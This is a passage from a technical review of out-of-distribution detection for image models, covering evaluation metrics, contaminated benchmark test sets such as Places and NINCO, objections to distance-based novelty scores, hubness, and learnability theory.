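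Distance in CLIP space is also an imperfect measure of how hard out-of-distribution images are to detect. A classifier that relies on texture may be confident about images that CLIP places far away, if they share a texture with a known class. CLIP may also place a scratched part close to a clean one, because it encodes the type of object better than the defect. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest checking the groups against how detectors perform on other models. OpenOOD already groups its ImageNet datasets by detectors' performance.

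### When OOD inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, which makes results comparable across test sets of different sizes. The number of false alarms, however, changes with the share of OOD inputs. If a detector with an FPR95 of 40% receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, it catches 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 ID inputs.

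| Share of OOD inputs | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 250 | 92% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 500 | 1% |

A better detector would not reduce the number of false alarms if the threshold still rejected 5% of ID inputs. With 10,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise 100 true alarms and 495 false ones. The 5% rejection rate is a convention for reporting results, not a recommendation for use.

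A user can choose a stricter rule and reject only 0.5% of ID inputs, which cuts the false alarms to about 50. FPR95 alone does not determine how many OOD inputs the detector would then catch. If the scores of ID and OOD inputs are both Gaussian with the same spread, an FPR95 of 40% corresponds to an AUROC of 91%. The stricter threshold then catches 25 of the 100 OOD inputs, so two thirds of the alarms are still false.

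Using the detector means accepting 495 false alarms to catch 60 of the 100 OOD inputs, all of which the system would otherwise mishandle. This is worthwhile if missing an OOD input is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm. That is plausible for an obstacle in front of a car, but doubtful for a photograph in a holiday album.

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) says that AUROC can be misleading when one class is much more common than the other. AUPR, the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of OOD inputs caught), does respond to the mix of classes. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, reports two versions of AUPR, one with ID images as the positive class and one with OOD images. But AUPR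 reflects the mix in the test, which usually depends on the sizes of the datasets. For example, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and the 10,000 OOD images from iNaturalist give a mix of 17% OOD, which a user is unlikely to encounter. Papers could instead report precision at a few stated OOD rates, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

### One threshold for all OOD datasets

A deployed detector needs a single threshold, chosen before the OOD inputs are known. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that benchmarks treat each OOD dataset as a separate task and may therefore use a different threshold for each. This affects FPR95 when the OOD inputs are the positive class, because the threshold must then detect 95% of each OOD dataset. When the ID inputs are the positive class, as in most results above, the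 threshold depends only on ID data, so it is the same for every OOD dataset.

One experiment compared ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, using CIFAR-10 as ID data. Each method was tested at two thresholds. The first rejected 5% of ID images. The second was tuned on CIFAR-100, a separate OOD set, so that the share of ID images rejected equalled the share of CIFAR-100 images accepted. The table gives percentages.

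| Detector | How they set the threshold | ID images rejected | Tiny ImageNet missed | LSUN missed | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 5% of ID images | 5.00 | 4.30 | 11.40 | 50.92 |
| ODIN | CIFAR-100 | 19.56 | 0.46 | 1.88 | 17.00 |
| SNGP | 5% of ID images | 5.00 | 14.11 | 5.02 | 4.95 |
| SNGP | CIFAR-100 | 16.22 | 3.19 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

ODIN misses 18.51% of house-number images when the threshold is chosen for them so that both error rates are equal, and 50.92% when the threshold is set to reject 5% of in-distribution images. Part of the difference arises because the first threshold also rejects more in-distribution images, 18.51% instead of 5%. Still, a reader who saw only the 18.51% miss rate would expect much better detection than a user with a 5% limit on false alarms would get.

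CIFAR-100 closely resembles CIFAR-10, so tuning on CIFAR-100 produced strict thresholds that caught most of the other OOD images but rejected 16% to 20% of ID images. Tuning on an easy OOD set would probably produce looser thresholds that reject fewer ID images but miss more OOD images.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also point out that two detectors can have the same AUROC while one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other a very narrow one. A narrow gap makes performance sensitive to small errors in the threshold. They propose a measure called AUTC, which requires scores between 0 and 1. It is the average of the areas under two curves, which show the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs missed at each threshold. A lower AUTC indicates better separation.

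AUTC is simpler than its definition suggests. The area under the first curve equals the mean ID score, and the area under the second equals 1 minus the mean OOD score. Therefore

$$
\mathrm{AUTC} = \tfrac12\bigl(1+\bar S_{\text{ID}}-\bar S_{\text{OOD}}\bigr),
$$

which depends only on the difference between the two mean scores.

This makes the measure sensitive to the scale of the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that four ID inputs have scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four OOD inputs have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The means are 0.4 and 0.7, so AUTC is 0.35. Taking the square root of every score raises AUTC to 0.39, although the inputs stay in the same order and the detector can therefore make exactly the same decisions. Switching a k-NN detector from cosine to Euclidean distance also takes the square root of every score, if one divides both distances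 by their maximum of 2. AUTC is therefore a poor way to compare detectors whose scores have different scales.

Their advice on thresholds does not depend on AUTC. They recommend choosing one threshold using ID data, or OOD data not used in the final test, and reporting both error rates at that threshold for every OOD dataset. They leave open whether a wider gap on a benchmark leads to more robust detection in practice.

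### OOD test sets that contain known objects

Both kinds of measurement depend on the images labelled OOD actually being OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this for ImageNet-1K in *In or Out?*. They treated an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of twelve test sets, left out the unclear ones, and counted how many of the rest showed an ImageNet object.

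| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has "hay", and a photograph of a lagoon may fit ImageNet's "seashore" or "lakeshore". Other images come from classes that don't overlap but happen to show an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures. Adaloglou and colleagues later described the percentages as class overlap, which is not quite right because they count both kinds of image.

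Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, and it can penalise the better ones most. In one photograph, a flying fox hangs in front of oranges. A ViT recognised the oranges, an ImageNet class, confidently enough that its detector accepted the image. ResNet-50, a weaker network, mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so its detector rejected the image. The benchmark counts the ViT's result as an error and the ResNet's as a success.

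Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of the contaminated images by removing them and retesting a ViT. On Places, FPR95 fell by 19.6 percentage points when they scored images by the highest class probability and by 26.3 points when they used the Mahalanobis distance. On Species, it fell by 25.6 and 33.2 points respectively. The Mahalanobis distance improved more on both datasets, so tests on the contaminated sets had underestimated its advantage.

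By a rough calculation, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of images with known objects, and no others, would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places. InterNeg's FPR95 there, reported in an earlier section, was 27.11%. Even if every unclear image were free of known objects, InterNeg must have rejected about 28% of the images in Places although they showed a known object. Much of its low FPR95 on this dataset therefore comes from rejections that are mistakes by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition.

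That conclusion depends on the definition. A user checking whether the main subject of a photograph belongs to a known class may want the detector to reject a desert road with a pole beside it. But a benchmark that mixes both kinds of image does not show which behaviour a detector has. Contamination may also help explain why OODD's memory bank did not improve MCM on Places.

The problem also affects near-OOD results. A perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40% on SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. The same detector would score zero on a clean set, so its average across the two would be 20%. Detectors that accept 50% to 65% of near-OOD images on average are therefore closer to the best possible result than they seem.

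### NINCO and the test sets in current use

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean alternative, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that were ambiguous or showed a known object. They also read the class definitions strictly. They left out the Sumatran orangutan because one of the names for ImageNet's orangutan class could cover it. The northern elephant seal qualifies because, unlike a sea lion, it has no external ears.

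NINCO's inspectors saw a ViT's five most likely classes for each image to help them remember ImageNet's thousand classes, so they may have been more likely to overlook objects that the ViT had missed. They also chose NINCO's classes to be varied and difficult, and more than half come from Species or iNaturalist, which collect photographs of living things. An FPR95 on NINCO therefore does not estimate how often a detector will fail in practice. The average class has only about 92 images, which makes results for single classes imprecise.

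Later work has added NINCO to the older sets without replacing them. The 2026 papers that introduced InterNeg, PWLR, MM-Log, DCAC and TTL all report results on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, as do Hu and colleagues. Their headline averages come from those four sets. The papers on InterNeg, PWLR and DCAC also include NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not include SUN, which shows scenes similar to those in Places, among the twelve sets they checked. PWLR's main test uses only a hundred ImageNet classes, so fewer objects count as known and contamination should be lower.

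*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes other alternatives to the older sets. Alongside NINCO, it covers ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes, and ImageNet-O, whose creators picked images that a ResNet-50 confidently misclassified. ImageNet-O is therefore hard for networks that resemble ResNet-50, but not necessarily for CLIP.

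## Is distance from the reference set a sound sign of novelty?

Results on clean test sets show how often distance works, but not why a new class should lie far from the known ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that there is often no reason to expect this. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. The score can therefore miss a new class that shares its features with a known one, or flag a known class that looks unusual.

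### New classes that share features with known ones

Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as the OOD class. The network did not have to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and the dogs' embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

CLIP is less prone to this problem because its training captions mention dogs, cats and many other things, but large-scale pretraining does not remove it. For each of twelve models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, which gives a rough upper limit on what a detector could achieve with those features. With ImageNet as ID data and the new classes of ImageNet-OOD, even the largest DINOv2 model fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC. They call this error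 irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might reduce it.

A limit of nearly 95% would still be far above what most detectors reach on such data. Much of the gap comes from embedding directions that do not help distinguish ID from OOD images. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to pick the best number of directions, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. But the directions that worked well for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a designer who does not know which OOD images will appear cannot choose the directions in advance. Herzog and Wang keep the directions in which class names differ, but this is a guess about which differences will matter.

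Density estimates have the same problem, because a more accurate model of the ID data can be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID and OOD data follow Gaussians with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the true ID density as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Using the density of a Gaussian centred far below zero, which is a poor model of the ID data, gives 92.1%, because it assigns low density only to high values.

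But the wrong model has the higher AUROC only because the OOD data happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 7.9%, while the true density would still give 85.5%. The true density is therefore safer for a user who doesn't know where OOD inputs will fall. The example shows that distance is rarely the best possible score for a particular kind of OOD input, which is a weaker claim than that distance measures the wrong thing.

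Li and colleagues found the same weakness in the obvious alternative, a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like the known classes.

### Known classes that look different

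A sketch of a known animal may lie further from the stored photographs than a photograph of an unknown object. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built their dataset to separate the effect of a new kind of object from that of a change in form. Its new classes come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's thousand, so the photographs look much alike and differ mainly in what they show. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, averaged over 13 convolutional ImageNet classifiers. The OOD images all come from ImageNet-OOD, while the ID images show known classes in different forms.

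| ID images | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 59.3 | 64.8 | 79.8 |
| Corrupted photographs | 39.7 | 43.6 | 55.5 |
| Illustrations, sculptures and similar (ImageNet-R) | 36.9 | 37.8 | 48.0 |
| Sketches | 26.3 | 30.7 | 46.4 |

With sketches, k-NN gave the known class a higher novelty score than the new class about 74% of the time. It came last of nine detectors in every row except the one for ImageNet-R. Even with ordinary photographs, it did only slightly better than guessing. It reached 76.0% when the OOD images came from OpenImage-O, which has a different source. Part of that increase may come from differences between the collections, but the classes in OpenImage-O may also be easier to detect.

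These results are a serious problem for k-NN on ordinary classifiers, but they do not transfer directly to CLIP because k-NN depends heavily on the encoder.

Some of the detectors' sensitivity to appearance exists before a network has learned anything. Yang and colleagues ran several detectors on five networks with random weights, for which no image should be more familiar than another. As expected, the AUROC for new classes was about 50%, which is chance level. But the detectors rated blurred photographs as unusual and noisy ones as familiar, so part of what they measure comes from the network's design.

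Comparing images with words doesn't avoid the problem, because CLIP-based detectors are also sensitive to appearance. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC more than 20% lower when the ID images are corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs. Training on a few images per class made detectors more sensitive to a change of style. CoOp and NegPrompt, two methods that learn the phrases they compare images with, lost noticeably more accuracy on ImageNet-R than on a new set of ordinary photographs.

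Differences in meaning still affect the scores. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorted images by how much they differed from the known data in meaning and in appearance. Most detectors gained nearly 40% in AUROC from the smallest difference in meaning to the largest. They worked best when the meaning changed a lot and the appearance only a little.

Standard benchmarks seldom include known classes in unfamiliar styles, so they don't reveal when a method is detecting a new style rather than a new class. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives an extreme example with handwritten digits as ID data. A score based on a network's early layers, designed to detect changes in appearance, separated the OOD datasets almost perfectly without needing to recognise new classes. Full-spectrum tests, which Zhang and colleagues include in their benchmark,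 count familiar classes in changed styles as ID, and the earlier methods did far worse on them.

A user can reduce these false alarms by storing examples of known classes in several styles, so that a sketch of a dog has other dog sketches nearby. This works for changes that the user expects, such as night-time images from a security camera, but storing sketches also makes the detector more likely to accept a sketch of an unknown animal.

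### When distances become nearly equal

Another objection comes from *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer et al., 1999), which showed that under broad conditions the distances from a point to its nearest and farthest neighbours become almost equal as dimensions are added.

If 10,000 stored vectors of length 1 point in random directions in three dimensions, a new random vector of length 1 typically has its nearest neighbour at a distance of about 0.02 and its farthest at almost 2. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of only 0.044. The nearest neighbour is then at about 1.29 and the farthest at about 1.53, so the nearest is not much closer than any other stored vector.

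Real embeddings are not random in this way. Magistri and colleagues found cosines between bird photographs that correspond to distances of about 0.45 within a species and 0.89 between species, which a detector can easily tell apart.

Extra dimensions can even help. Suppose ID data are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and OOD data have the same centre but a standard deviation of 1.1. With two coordinates, distance from the centre separates them with an AUROC of 55%. With 512 coordinates, the AUROC is 98%, because the small differences add up while the random variation averages out. If only one of the 512 coordinates had the larger spread, the AUROC would be about 50%. The effect of extra dimensions therefore depends on how many of them differ between ID and OOD data, so the objection is again about irrelevant directions.

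### Hubs

High-dimensional data also tend to contain hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović and colleagues described them in 2010. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) attributes hubs to points near the centre of the data being closer than average to all the others.

Suppose image embeddings have 512 coordinates and are random except that each has a cosine of 0.7 with the average direction of the data. The cosine between two of them then averages 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.023. Now suppose a reference set holds 1,000 such images plus one that is more central, with a cosine of 0.8 with the average direction. The central image's cosine with a new image averages 0.56, which is about as high as the largest cosine among the other 1,000 usually is. The central image is therefore the nearest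 neighbour of roughly 44% of new images, whereas an equal share would be 0.1%.

A hub in the reference set mostly affects OOD inputs. Suppose a detector accepts any image with a cosine of at least 0.65 to its nearest stored image. A known image with a neighbour at 0.9 passes whether or not the hub is there. An OOD image whose nearest neighbour other than the hub is at 0.60 should fail, but it passes if its cosine with the hub is 0.66. Using the second-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest cancels the effect of a single hub, though not of several.

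Hubs occur in models built on CLIP. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) tested text-to-video search systems, including one based on CLIP, and found that they returned a few videos extremely often and others never. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counted how often each image appeared among the 15 nearest neighbours of text queries in plain CLIP, and also found hubs. Both papers compare texts with images or videos, so they do not show how often hubs hide OOD images from a detector that compares images with one another.

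Text-based detectors can have a similar problem. *MINER* (2026) describes Deguchi and colleagues' finding that one text can score highly against many unrelated images. If such a text were a class name, the detector would accept too many OOD images, and if it were a negative text, the detector would wrongly flag known images as OOD.

One of the two kinds of correction for hubs is centring, which subtracts the average embedding from every vector. In the example above, centring the vectors and rescaling them to length 1 would make the central image hardly more likely than any other to be the nearest neighbour. But centring would also discard each image's similarity to the average image, which might be what identifies an X-ray among holiday photographs.

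Scaling adjusts the similarities instead. *Balance Act* (2023), for example, uses stored samples of queries and searchable items to lower the similarity between queries and hubs. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* describes scaling as the more effective approach for text-image search.

A correction that improves search may still harm OOD detection. Cross-domain similarity local scaling, which *MINER* uses, subtracts from each similarity the query's average similarity to its nearest neighbours and the stored item's average similarity to its own. The query's average is the same for every item in a search, so subtracting it does not change their order. But that average is itself a k-NN score for OOD detection, so subtracting it could remove much of the signal. Subtracting only the stored item's average gives something close to the local outlier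 factor, which did much worse than plain k-NN in Sun and colleagues' test. A more cautious approach is to count how often each stored image is the nearest neighbour of held-out known images, and inspect the stored images with extreme counts.

### What learning theory rules out

The objections so far concern particular encoders and distances. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their earlier *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), examines whether any method could work in general. They call detection learnable if one algorithm, given enough ID examples, comes as close as desired to the best available rule for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

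Without restrictions on the pairs of ID and OOD distributions, OOD detection is not learnable for any set of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The difficulty arises where the two distributions overlap. Suppose an embedding is twice as likely under the ID distribution as under the OOD one. Accepting it is the better decision if fewer than two thirds of inputs are OOD, and rejecting it is better if more are. No number of ID examples can determine which decision is better, because they give no information about the OOD density or the share of OOD inputs.

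Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for ID and OOD distributions that never produce the same input. It holds under three conditions:

- The available rules have a finite VC dimension, which limits how many points they can divide in every possible way. Networks of a fixed size normally meet this condition.
- For every input, at least one rule would reject it.
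- There is no finite limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that the problem remains even when a detector may use any rule. However many examples the detector has, OOD data could lie between them. If a share α of the inputs is OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for every such pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions. At 10% OOD, that bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

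These worst-case results rule out a detector that works against every possible OOD distribution, but we can infer little from them about how often a given detector fails on the inputs it receives. Fang and colleagues also identify when detection is learnable if the input space is bounded and only a finite number of ID distributions can occur. It is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, some rule comes as close as desired to the best performance both on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

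Garov and Chaudhuri's positive result applies to nearest-neighbour detection when every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input. Their method accepts any input within τ of an ID example, so it is a k-NN detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Under this assumption, it never accepts an OOD input, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as ID examples accumulate.

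If the ID data also fit within a region of known size, then for any desired accuracy, some fixed number of examples is enough. CLIP's embeddings meet that condition because they have length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart. But the number of examples can be impractically large. Covering the whole sphere in 512 dimensions takes more than 10¹⁶⁰ balls of radius 0.5. About 10,000 might be enough if the data varied in only ten directions, so the guarantee is useful only when real embeddings vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

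The user also has to know τ. The usual rule of accepting 95% of ID inputs sets a threshold without any information about the gap, and near-OOD inputs may leave no gap. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection can still be learnable without a gap if the distributions do not overlap and one of the two densities changes no faster than a known rate. Sun and colleagues' density theorem assumes instead that OOD data are spread evenly. Each positive result depends on knowledge of the data that the ID examples alone do not supply.

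None of this theory covers a person who chooses inputs to defeat the detector. Adaloglou and colleagues report that deliberately altered images cut the AUROC of nearest-neighbour detection on CLIP ViT-G from 87.6% to 50.3%, about the same as guessing. It is unclear whether newer encoders or detectors resist such images better. Until there is evidence that they do, it is safer to treat distance as a check for accidental novelty than as a security measure.

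### New to the reference set or new to the model

CLIP's training data probably covered most things that a user's reference set leaves out, which makes them easier to detect. If the set contains only dogs, CLIP has already learned features that distinguish a bicycle from them, so the bicycle's embedding should lie far from the set.

An object unlike anything in the training data is a harder case. The encoder may lack features for what makes it unusual, and may place it beside a known class with a similar colour or outline. The most novel inputs could therefore be among the hardest to detect, as with the dogs that were embedded among the cats.

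Some of Adaloglou and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-O takes its OOD images. A ConvNext model with unchanged pretrained features and a linear layer trained on the thousand known classes had an AUROC of 94.9% on ImageNet-O, compared with 85.8% for a version fine-tuned on those classes. Fine-tuning may have weakened distinctions present in the pretrained features. Pretraining on the same images cannot fully explain the difference, because AUROC also fell from 95.4% to 88.8% on NINCO, whose images come from other sources. The scores were based on the classifier's outputs, so the effect on k-NN could differ.

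If familiarity does help, benchmarks built from everyday photographs will overstate how well CLIP-based detectors handle objects that are new to CLIP as well as to the reference set. A newly described defect in a machine part would be a harder test than another species of flower.

Which kind of novelty matters depends on the task. A system that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes needs to reject anything outside the list, even if CLIP was trained on many similar images, and distance from the reference set is a reasonable tool for that. A robot that relies on a pretrained model to interpret its surroundings needs a warning when the model's embeddings are unreliable. Distance from a small reference set cannot provide that warning, because it would flag a bicycle that the model represents well but that is missing from the set, and it might accept an object that the model wrongly embeds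 close to a stored one.

To test whether an encoder suits an unusual domain, a user can collect a few examples from two categories that people easily tell apart, such as intact and cracked welds, and check whether each example's nearest neighbours mostly belong to its own category. If they don't, a short distance in that domain is weak evidence that an input is familiar.
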